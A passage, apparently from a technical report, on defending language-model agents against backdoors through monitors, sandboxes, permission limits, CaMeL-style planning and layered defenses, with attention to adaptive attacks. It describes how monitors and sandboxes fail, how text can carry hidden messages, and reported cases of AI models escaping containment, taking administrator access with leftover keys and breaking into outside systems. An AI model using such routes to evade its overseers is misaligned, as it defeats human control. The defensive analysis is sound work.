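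Session levels help if the private data comes from a labeled source, because they block outgoing messages however little each one contains. For text, the operator can look for patterns across many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends this after an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack on Anthropic's system cost only about $330, but it took about 660,000 queries. That many queries would be conspicuous, and the accounts used were exempt from the bans that repeated flags would normally bring. Someone with a working password doesn't have to overcome the model's refusals, but still has to get past the classifier and may leave a similar trail of queries.

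### Weaker monitors and related monitors

Operators often choose a monitor that is smaller than the model it watches, because the monitor has to read everything the model produces. A small monitor may not recognize a flaw in code that it could not have written. *Back to Basics* reports that weaker monitors get better at finding such flaws when they are given hints from formal analysis, which examines a program's logic mathematically. Running tests on the program also helps, because even a weak model can recognize that the program has returned the wrong person's records.

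Using the suspect model as its own monitor closes the gap in ability between monitor and model, but *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own. The effect it reports is largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions. Presenting the action in a new conversation, without indicating who proposed it, should reduce this bias, but it can't remove blind spots that the writer and the reviewer share. *The End of Code Review* (2026) therefore suggests having several different models review code and requiring them to agree.

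A monitor built on the same base model as the agent could have the same backdoor. The material it reads may contain the trigger, such as the year in a code comment or a user's question about a tax audit. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged the actions of other Claude models. Hiding the agent's own text from the monitor prevents the agent from persuading it, but the monitor still reads the user's messages, which could activate a shared backdoor.

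A monitor from another developer reduces this risk, and the operator may not lose much by switching. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about equally good at monitoring agents' actions. For the topic case, the operator can also add an ordinary program that no trigger in the text can influence, to check each recipient against an approved list.

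## Sandboxing and limits on permissions

A program that checks email recipients against an approved list doesn't need to detect whether an email is harmful. It blocks every email to an unlisted recipient, whether the email is a leak, an honest mistake, or a useful message to someone the user forgot to list. Limits like this work only if harm has to pass through a channel that the defender can close.

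Suppose that a model π can affect the world only through a series of actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T, and that an ordinary program outside the model lets action *a*_t through only if it is in a permitted set *A*_t. Then

harm(π) ≤ max { harm(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) : every *a*_t is in *A*_t }.

The right-hand side of the bound does not contain π, so the bound is the same for an honest model, a backdoored one, and one with a conditional habit that nobody planted. The defender need not assume anything about the model's honesty or about a trigger. But the outside program must work, the model must have no way around it, and the worst permitted series of actions must be tolerable.

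A sandbox restricts which files, programs and networks anything running inside it can reach. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its current task requires. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where the labeled data may go, however many steps it passes through. All three limit the model's permitted actions without examining the model itself. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything to whoever planted a backdoor in it.

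### The layers around an agent

The innermost layer is isolated execution, in which the agent runs its commands in a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only the files for the task. The operator deletes the machine afterwards. In tests described in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a malicious message that spread from one agent to the next succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The most effective written warning to the agents reduced its success from 65% to 37%, while temporary sandboxes reduced it to zero. Those agents had no backdoor, but the sandbox works the same way whatever the reason for an agent's behavior. Few people seem to use it, though, as none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

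Network limits should block everything except a short list of destinations. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, because an agent can usually find one that isn't on it. Even a permitted site can be a problem if anyone can post and read messages there, because the agent can post data for an attacker to collect.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should grant few permissions and expire quickly. For example, a key might let an agent read one mailbox for ten minutes, but not delete it or read any others. Limiting permissions matters more against a backdoored agent, because the agent can do its damage while the key is still valid. Quick expiry mainly prevents later reuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model that used key material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. Keeping keys out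 of the sandbox and having a separate program add them to approved requests is safer still.

The operator should keep private data away from outgoing channels. An agent with *r* private sources and *s* outgoing channels has *r* × *s* possible routes for a leak, so it has none if either number is zero. Five sources and four channels make 20 routes, and one more channel adds five.

When a task needs an action that cannot be undone, such as a payment, deletion or publication, a person should approve it, provided that such requests are rare enough to get proper attention. An ordinary program should write the request from the actual tool call, so that the user sees the real recipient and attachment instead of the agent's description of them. Even then, a series of steps can cause harm even if each step looks acceptable, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)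 reports from the company's own use of a model.

The remaining layers limit damage after something has gone wrong. Logs help only if the agent can't edit them, and backups only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. Restoring a backup can also bring back a malicious instruction stored in the agent's memory, and it can't reverse a disclosure. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model got past its sandbox and submitted its solution to a public programming contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

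### Taking away the topic agent's permissions

Zhang and Pei's topic-triggered attack needs an agent that can read stored private data and send requests to any address. They say this combination is common among people who run open-weight models themselves. In their tests on three models, which used invented user profiles, the trigger set off the malicious behavior more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%.

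Suppose the agent given the earlier request, "Check my inbox and list the documents I need for my tax audit," can read, send, and delete email, share files, run commands with network access, and search the web. Each row of the table removes another of these permissions, in addition to those removed in earlier rows.

| Permission removed | Outgoing channels left | Can the leak still happen? | What the user loses |
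|---|---|---|---|
| None | Email, shared files, commands, web | Yes | Nothing |
| Deleting email | Email, shared files, commands, web | Yes | Automatic tidying of the inbox |
| Running commands | Email, shared files, web | Yes | Calculations and file conversion |
| Sending email | Shared files, web | Yes | Sending, though the agent can still write drafts |
| Sharing files | Web | Yes | Shared folders |
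| Searching the web | None | No | Looking up tax rules |
| Reading email | None | No | The task itself |

A data leak stops only when the operator closes every outgoing channel. Removing email alone would not have stopped Zhang and Pei's agents, which leaked data through a lookup tool. An operator who thinks of web search as a way to get information could easily forget that every query also sends information out.

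This request needs only permission to read the inbox and reply to the user. An agent that starts with just those two permissions can do the task and has no tool for leaking the result. But the chat window must not load images or pages from addresses in the reply, because loading them could send the result to an outside server.

The user may also want the agent to check the tax office's current rules. The operator can give that job to a separate agent that has web access but no private data, and pass its findings to the agent that reads the inbox. Information then flows only from the web agent to the inbox agent. The inbox agent must not choose the search terms, because it could put private data in them. The user therefore has to say what to look up before the inbox agent has read the emails, which is less convenient.

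### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, makes this separation finer. The researchers built it against prompt injection, not backdoors. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the tax audit, the program searches the inbox, extracts a list of documents and shows it to the user.
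2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, such as a list or a date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance.

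An email can therefore change the contents of the list but can't add a step to the program. The records apply information-flow control to individual values. If the interpreter computes *v* from *v*₁, …, *v*_k, then

readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*v*_k),

which means that only people allowed to read every ingredient may read the result. If the user and an accountant may read one email and only the user may read another, a summary of both can go only to the user. The session level described earlier is cruder, because it would also restrict messages that have nothing to do with either email.

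With these guarantees, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defense. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. The average drop in completed tasks is small for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, but the design handles some tasks badly. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, for example, nobody can write the plan before reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and if the rules are too strict, the agent will keep asking the user for approval.

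### When the planning model is suspect

CaMeL protects its plan by keeping attacker-written text away from the planner. A backdoor undermines this protection because the attacker has already influenced the planner's weights. If the trigger is a topic, the user's own question can contain it, and the planner could then write a program that searches the inbox and sends the results to a stranger. Fixing the plan in advance would then only ensure that the interpreter follows a malicious plan.

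The interpreter still records that the results came from a private inbox, and it blocks the message because the stranger is not a permitted reader. This protection works only if the planner can't set the labels, change the rules or approve its own exceptions. Even then, the planner could reveal a little through its choice of permitted actions, for example by looking up one public page if a private fact is true and another if it is false. CaMeL has a strict mode for this, which treats everything that depends on a private condition as private too, but this further reduces the system's usefulness.

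A suspect model in the second position is less dangerous because it has no tools. If a trigger in an email activates it, it can still return a false list of documents or a wrong address. The rules would again block private data from going to the wrong address, but the false list would reach the user.

An operator who distrusts the planner can show the user the planner's program before it runs. The program for the tax audit has three steps, so an extra step that sends something would stand out to a user who can read the program. For routine requests, the operator can skip the planner and let the user choose from programs that people have written and tested. This gives up much of an agent's flexibility, but no trigger in the request can change a program that already exists.

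### Containment and halting at OpenAI

All of these guarantees assume that the sandbox and the outside program work as intended, which is less certain with very capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment where their hacking skills were being tested and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an evaluator that investigated the breach, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had planted a backdoor in these models, so the breach is evidence only about containment.

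A second failure followed on September 20, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

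OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not think that training a model to behave well can yet prevent harm on its own. Frontier models train with no live internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. SecurityWeek adds that OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that compromising one job is not enough to reach the internet.

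The models still have to practice searching the web, so OpenAI gives them a large stored copy of it. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the containment continually. The results in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, include escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. According to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), the attacking models had the system's source code and found a flaw in nearly every supporting service they tested, such as those for logging and authentication. OpenAI says it can't cut the system off completely, because training needs some outside services.

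These tests favored the attacker, since a model inside a sandbox would not normally have the sandbox's source code. They also let OpenAI find flaws before a model found them during a training run. But they make it hard to treat any sandbox as a perfect barrier, especially one set up by an ordinary company without a comparable testing budget. A backdoor that always runs the same command would probably fail against a sandbox its author had never seen, but a capable agent that looks for weaknesses once the trigger appears is much harder to contain.

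OpenAI built a central system for stopping models that tracks every job in its research infrastructure. In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output will also stop if the system itself fails. The halt acts on the servers that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop.

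That is about 250 times faster than in September, but the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop the model. With the same delays for the alert and the acknowledgment, the agent would still have been online for nearly 16 minutes. The topic agent needs only one message to leak a file, so a halt would usually come too late for the first victim, though it could protect later ones. In the date case, an operator who notices a rise in insecure code can stop the model everywhere at once, but then has to find the code it has already written.

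OpenAI loosens the isolation when its employees start using a model for their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. This is a reasonable choice for a company that trained the model itself, though the model may still have harmful behavior that nobody planted. An operator who got the model from an untrusted source has much less reason to loosen isolation in this way.

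### What permitted channels still let through

A sandbox can't stop harm that is in the output the user asked for. Bad medical advice reaches the patient the same way good advice does, and in the password case the harmful answer is the permitted output. In the date case, the sandbox protects the computer where the model writes the code, but the developer then merges that code into a product, where it runs with the product's permissions instead of the model's.

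Least privilege can still help at that point if the developer applies it to the finished program. The customer search in the date case only needs to read names and order numbers. If its database account is limited to reading those fields, an attacker who exploits the flaw can't read passwords or delete records. The customers' names remain exposed, but the developer has reduced the damage without finding the flaw or suspecting the date.

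Permitted text can also carry hidden data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an experiment in which altered models concealed 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy, or over 97% when three versions were available. Thirty-two bits are enough to encode a nine-digit identity number. Human readers had trouble telling these texts from normal ones, so checking each text before it leaves would not be reliable. Information-flow control avoids this problem by treating any summary of private emails as private, whatever it appears to contain, so the user must approve even harmless summaries before they go to anyone else.

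Sandboxes also fail because of simple setup mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, it found six in which models had compromised the systems of real organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it on. Before putting a model in a sandbox, and again after every change, an operator should therefore use an ordinary program inside it to try to reach the outside.

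Operators tend to add permissions over time, because each one solves an immediate problem and its effect in combination with the others is hard to see. Suppose an operator adds one permission a week, and each has a 2% chance of completing a route for a leak. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. In the tests of the spreading message, a filter on commands prevented immediate damage but left the malicious instruction in the agents' files, where it could take effect if their permissions changed.

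An agent that has handled tax questions for a year without leaking anything has given little evidence that its weights contain no backdoor if it had no way to send data out during that year. Operators are still likely to treat that record as a reason to give the agent more permissions. They can guard against this by making each added permission expire when the task that needed it ends, and by having a program list the new routes it would open from private data to the outside before anyone grants it.

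## How the defenses fare against attackers who know them

Most of the attack success rates quoted so far come from backdoors that were not designed to evade the defense being tested. That is a reasonable first experiment, but most of these defenses are public, so attackers can read about them before planting a backdoor.

### What a fair test requires

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for testing defenses against adversarial examples, and the rules apply equally well to backdoors. Testers must assume that the attacker knows the defense, and the defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but one fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the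 expected output from the observed one.

Tests without an attacker tend to miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searching for the failure may find it much faster, and one who planted it already knows which inputs trigger it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has specified the defense completely. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker may adapt the attack again. For backdoors, the attacker may therefore train the model after studying the defense. The same paper recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting the defense as beaten on that input if any of them succeeds. If one attack works on half the inputs and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%,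 but an attacker who can use either always succeeds.

A fair score therefore combines attack success with the loss of usefulness:

score(*D*) = max over *a* of ASR(*a*, *D*), provided that *U*₀ − *U*(*D*) ≤ *c*.

Here *D* is the defense, *a* is any attack built with knowledge of it, and ASR is the attack success rate. *U*₀ and *U*(*D*) measure performance on ordinary tasks without and with the defense, and *c* is the loss in performance the operator will accept. Without that limit, a system that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

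Nobody can try every attack, so a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Researchers have often stopped looking for stronger attacks too early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

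People were still better than software at breaking the defenses. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that grade attacks can themselves be fooled.

### Adapting before and after the model ships

An attacker can adapt to a defense during training or after it. Whoever trains the model can design the backdoor to evade a known defense, and whoever supplies the trigger can try different versions of the message until one gets through.

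The defender can still respond to the trainer's preparations, because the weights stop changing once the model arrives. Kalavasis and colleagues, who proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor with the weights, say that slight noise or a second model that corrects typos might stop their own backdoor. They also expect that a modified backdoor could get past those fixes, but the trainer would have to put it in a new model. A defender who already has the old model can apply a fix and keep using it unless the supplier sends an update.

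Changing the defense helps only if the attacker hasn't prepared for the alternatives. An attacker who trains the model to use a topic as its trigger defeats every faithful paraphrasing model, so the defender gains nothing by switching between them. A limit on outgoing messages, or another defense that relies on a different assumption, is much harder to prepare for.

Randomness is less useful against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a defender has three rewriting models, and the password survives two of them. If the defender draws one at random for each message, the attacker can keep resending the message. The chance that five attempts all fail is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. If the defender instead picks one model in secret and keeps it, there is a one-in-three chance that the password never works, however often the attacker sends it, and otherwise it works every time. Carlini and colleagues'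 rules allow the defender to keep fresh randomness secret, but the defender also needs to limit the number of attempts.

This problem doesn't arise in the date and topic cases, because nobody is retrying a trigger. Choosing a defense after delivery therefore helps more in those cases than in the password case, but the defender still has to find a defense whose assumption holds.

### What 183 papers tested

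Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Their introduction states that researchers almost never test defenses against adaptive attackers, but they found that about 58% of the papers considered one, with roughly 55% doing so at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Considering an adaptive attacker is weak evidence that a defense will withstand one, since the papers proposing the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 had also done so.

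Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of the attack's stealthiness, meaning how hard the trigger or its effects are to notice, and about 5% reported how long the defense took to run. The five most commonly used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

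Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments of their own to see how much this matters, and 2,798 finished successfully. They compared 15 defenses on four types of image classifier and three datasets, using five published attacks and different amounts of poisoned data. The completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

Several defenses did well on small images and failed on large ones. PDB kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10% on handwritten digits, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K, keeping attack success at or below 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Every other defense either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

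Metasift is not a general solution, however. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, it left accuracy at about 12% even when nobody had poisoned the data. It also has to be run on the training data before training begins, so someone who receives a finished model can't use it.

Abad and colleagues ran these experiments with each defense's default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. But they also applied the same five attacks to every defense instead of designing a new attack around each one. The results show how poorly the defenses generalize, but an attacker who prepared for a specific defense could do even more damage.

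All the experiments were on images, so the percentages don't measure how often a defense would fail on a language model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* explains that researchers had to adapt image attacks because text consists of separate tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Language models can also acquire backdoors at more stages, including instruction training and training on human feedback. A backdoor in an image classifier usually produces a wrong label, while one in a language model can produce subtly insecure code.

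The warning about scale probably carries over to language models. Fine-Pruning worked well on small image and speech networks but did much worse on language models, which fits the pattern Abad and colleagues found. But their experiments did not cover measures such as checking an agent's recipients or cutting its network connection, which a language model's operator can use regardless of what happens inside the model.

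Evaluations of defenses for language models also have to measure whether the model remains useful. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a purpose-built backdoor survived seven defenses. Pruning removed the backdoor only at a level that also cut the model's score on a broad knowledge and reasoning test from 47.2% to 21.8%.

### Lessons from defending Gemini

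The most detailed account of adaptive testing by a large developer is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes how Google DeepMind tested whether text in an email or calendar entry could make its Gemini models send a user's private data to an attacker. The payload resembles the one in the topic case, but nobody had tampered with the models' weights.

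The researchers tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attack methods. They first used attacks developed against the undefended model, then developed new, adaptive attacks against each defense. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defended model gave misleading feedback to the automated search for attacks. A fair test should therefore run both attacks and count whichever succeeds more often.

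Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the older model, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar test and 53.6% of the time in an email test. They say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old prompts.

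Adding a second defense to Gemini 2.5, a written warning against revealing private information placed after the untrusted text, lowered the attack's success rate to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning had limited the same kind of attack to 10.8%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the warning, though the comparison involves two different models. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be suited to their simple tests, in which the attacker needed only one extra tool call, and that it could also stop users from deliberately sharing data.

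Old attacks are a misleading test of defenses against backdoors too, but the training method doesn't carry over because it requires working attacks. Google could generate thousands to train on, while a defender who doesn't know the trigger has none. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training without the trigger taught some models to recognize it more precisely. Warnings are also weaker against backdoors, because they rely on the model following instructions, and a malicious trainer can teach the model to ignore warnings when the trigger is present.

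The attacks also take different amounts of effort. Finding the best injections against Gemini 2.5 took about 2,000 queries, which an operator might notice, while someone with a working password doesn't need to search. However, the 94.6% figure reflects an attacker who could keep improving the text, and nobody can improve a date trigger this way once the model has shipped.

Defenses outside the model can hold up better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system that combined measures to stop untrusted text from influencing the model's answers with a boundary, backed by a proof, that prevented such text from authorizing actions. The text measures stopped 94% of fixed attacks and did modestly worse against attackers who adapted. The adaptive attackers sometimes changed the task or the format, for example by getting the model to write a haiku, but none of their 12 attempts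 to authorize an action worked. Twelve failed attempts alone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, so the proof is the better reason for confidence.

### Whether layers fail together

No single defense covers all three example cases, so operators want to combine several. If three defenses each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1³) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the combined rate is still 10%. Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit, as it does with models that share a backdoor.

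In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods for training safe AI systems against seven conditions that could make them fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several methods. They suggest that a less reliable method can be the better investment if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

For two layers, the calculation needs only one more number. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

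*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on an agent's actions, applied before the actions run, miss the same ones. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent (a correlation of about 0.43). Using judges from different companies made little difference. When one of the judges was paired with a set of fixed rules that missed 13.4% on its own, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independence.

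A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When Yang extended the fixed rules to cover more cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an area they hadn't been written for, so a layer can be too weak to help much even if it fails independently of the others.

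Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who has read the rules can propose an action that none of them matches. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven layers against jailbreaks from an attacker who knew the defenses. They point out that "failing together" can mean three different things:

1. The attacker can get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different prompt for each.
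2. One prompt gets past several layers.
3. The attacker can get past the whole system when all the layers are running.

The formula above covers single prompts, but an operator needs to know how the whole system performs. Results for one layer don't predict results for the whole system, because a prompt written to pass one layer may fail at the next, and some layers change what later layers receive.

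On an older chat model with 7 billion parameters, one attack method succeeded 74% of the time without any defense. A separate model that classified prompts and answers reduced this to 3%. A defense that randomly altered the prompt and took a vote reduced it to 65%, and the other five defenses made no clear difference. A different attack method got past the classifier 19% of the time. The system therefore depended almost entirely on the classifier, whose effectiveness varied with the attack. All the defenses together also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate results.

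Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem, but they still recommend detectors for stopping less sophisticated attackers. All of these tests used jailbreaks and prompt injections. There is less direct evidence on combining defenses against backdoors, so it makes sense to first check whether two defenses rely on the same assumption.

| Pair of defenses | Shared assumption | What would defeat both |
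|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing and random word deletion | The trigger is in the wording | A topic that runs through the whole message |
| Pruning and detection from internal activity | The backdoor works separately from ordinary skills | A backdoor that uses the same parts of the network as ordinary tasks |
| CleanGen and merging with a clean model | A closely related model is clean | A backdoor in the base model they share |
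| An output classifier and human review | Someone or something can recognize the harm | Subtly insecure code |
| Paraphrasing and an output classifier | None | A trigger that survives rewriting, with a payload that looks harmless |
| Comparing agents' actions and limiting permissions | None | A backdoor shared by the agents, with an outgoing channel left open |

The last two pairs are better combinations because an attacker has to solve two separate problems. But the defenses in each pair are not statistically independent, so multiplying their miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often an attack gets past both. A miss rate of 10% is an average over some set of attacks, and a malicious trainer doesn't pick from that set at random. For example, a backdoor triggered by a topic, with insecure code as its payload, would get past both paraphrasing and an ordinary text classifier.

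In the best combinations of defenses, evading one makes it harder to evade another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, evading pruning left a backdoor exposed to retraining. Attackers may face a similar tradeoff with agents, since a leak small enough to look like normal work is less likely to alert a monitor but gives them less data.

In the table below, "informed" means that the attacker knew the defense. The models and attacks differ too much between tests to rank the defenses by these percentages.

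| Defense | Assumption | What breaks it | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or filtering the input | The trigger is in wording that the task doesn't need | A topic, or a trigger in text that must stay unchanged | Informed: an attacker got around voice anonymization in Krčo and colleagues' tests |
| Random noise and voting | The trigger is small or fragile, and the model behaves well on similar inputs | A backdoor that covers all similar inputs | Jailbreaks, not backdoors: success fell only from 74% to 65% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests |
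| Pruning and retraining | The defender can weaken the backdoor without weakening useful skills | A backdoor that relies on the same weights as those skills | A purpose-built backdoor survived until pruning cut a test score by more than half |
| Merging with a clean model | The base model is trustworthy | A backdoor already in the base model | Informed: 8.6% to 15.3% of attacks still succeeded in Chen and colleagues' tests |
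| Comparing several models | The models don't share a backdoor | Shared training data or a common ancestor | Wrong answers as the payload got past CleanGen about 70% of the time in *Merge Hijacking* |
| Detecting an active trigger | The trigger leaves an unusual trace | A payload that closely resembles normal behavior | BEAT missed a purpose-built backdoor entirely |
| Monitoring outputs and actions | The harm is recognizable from what the monitor sees | Harm that looks ordinary or is spread over many outputs | Informed, for forbidden text: one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. For insecure code: CodeShield missed three of four kinds of flaw |
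| Sandboxing and limits on permissions | The harm must pass through a channel that the defender controls | Harm in the permitted output, or a flaw in the sandbox | Informed: no unauthorized actions in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, but OpenAI's models escaped virtual machines when they had the source code |
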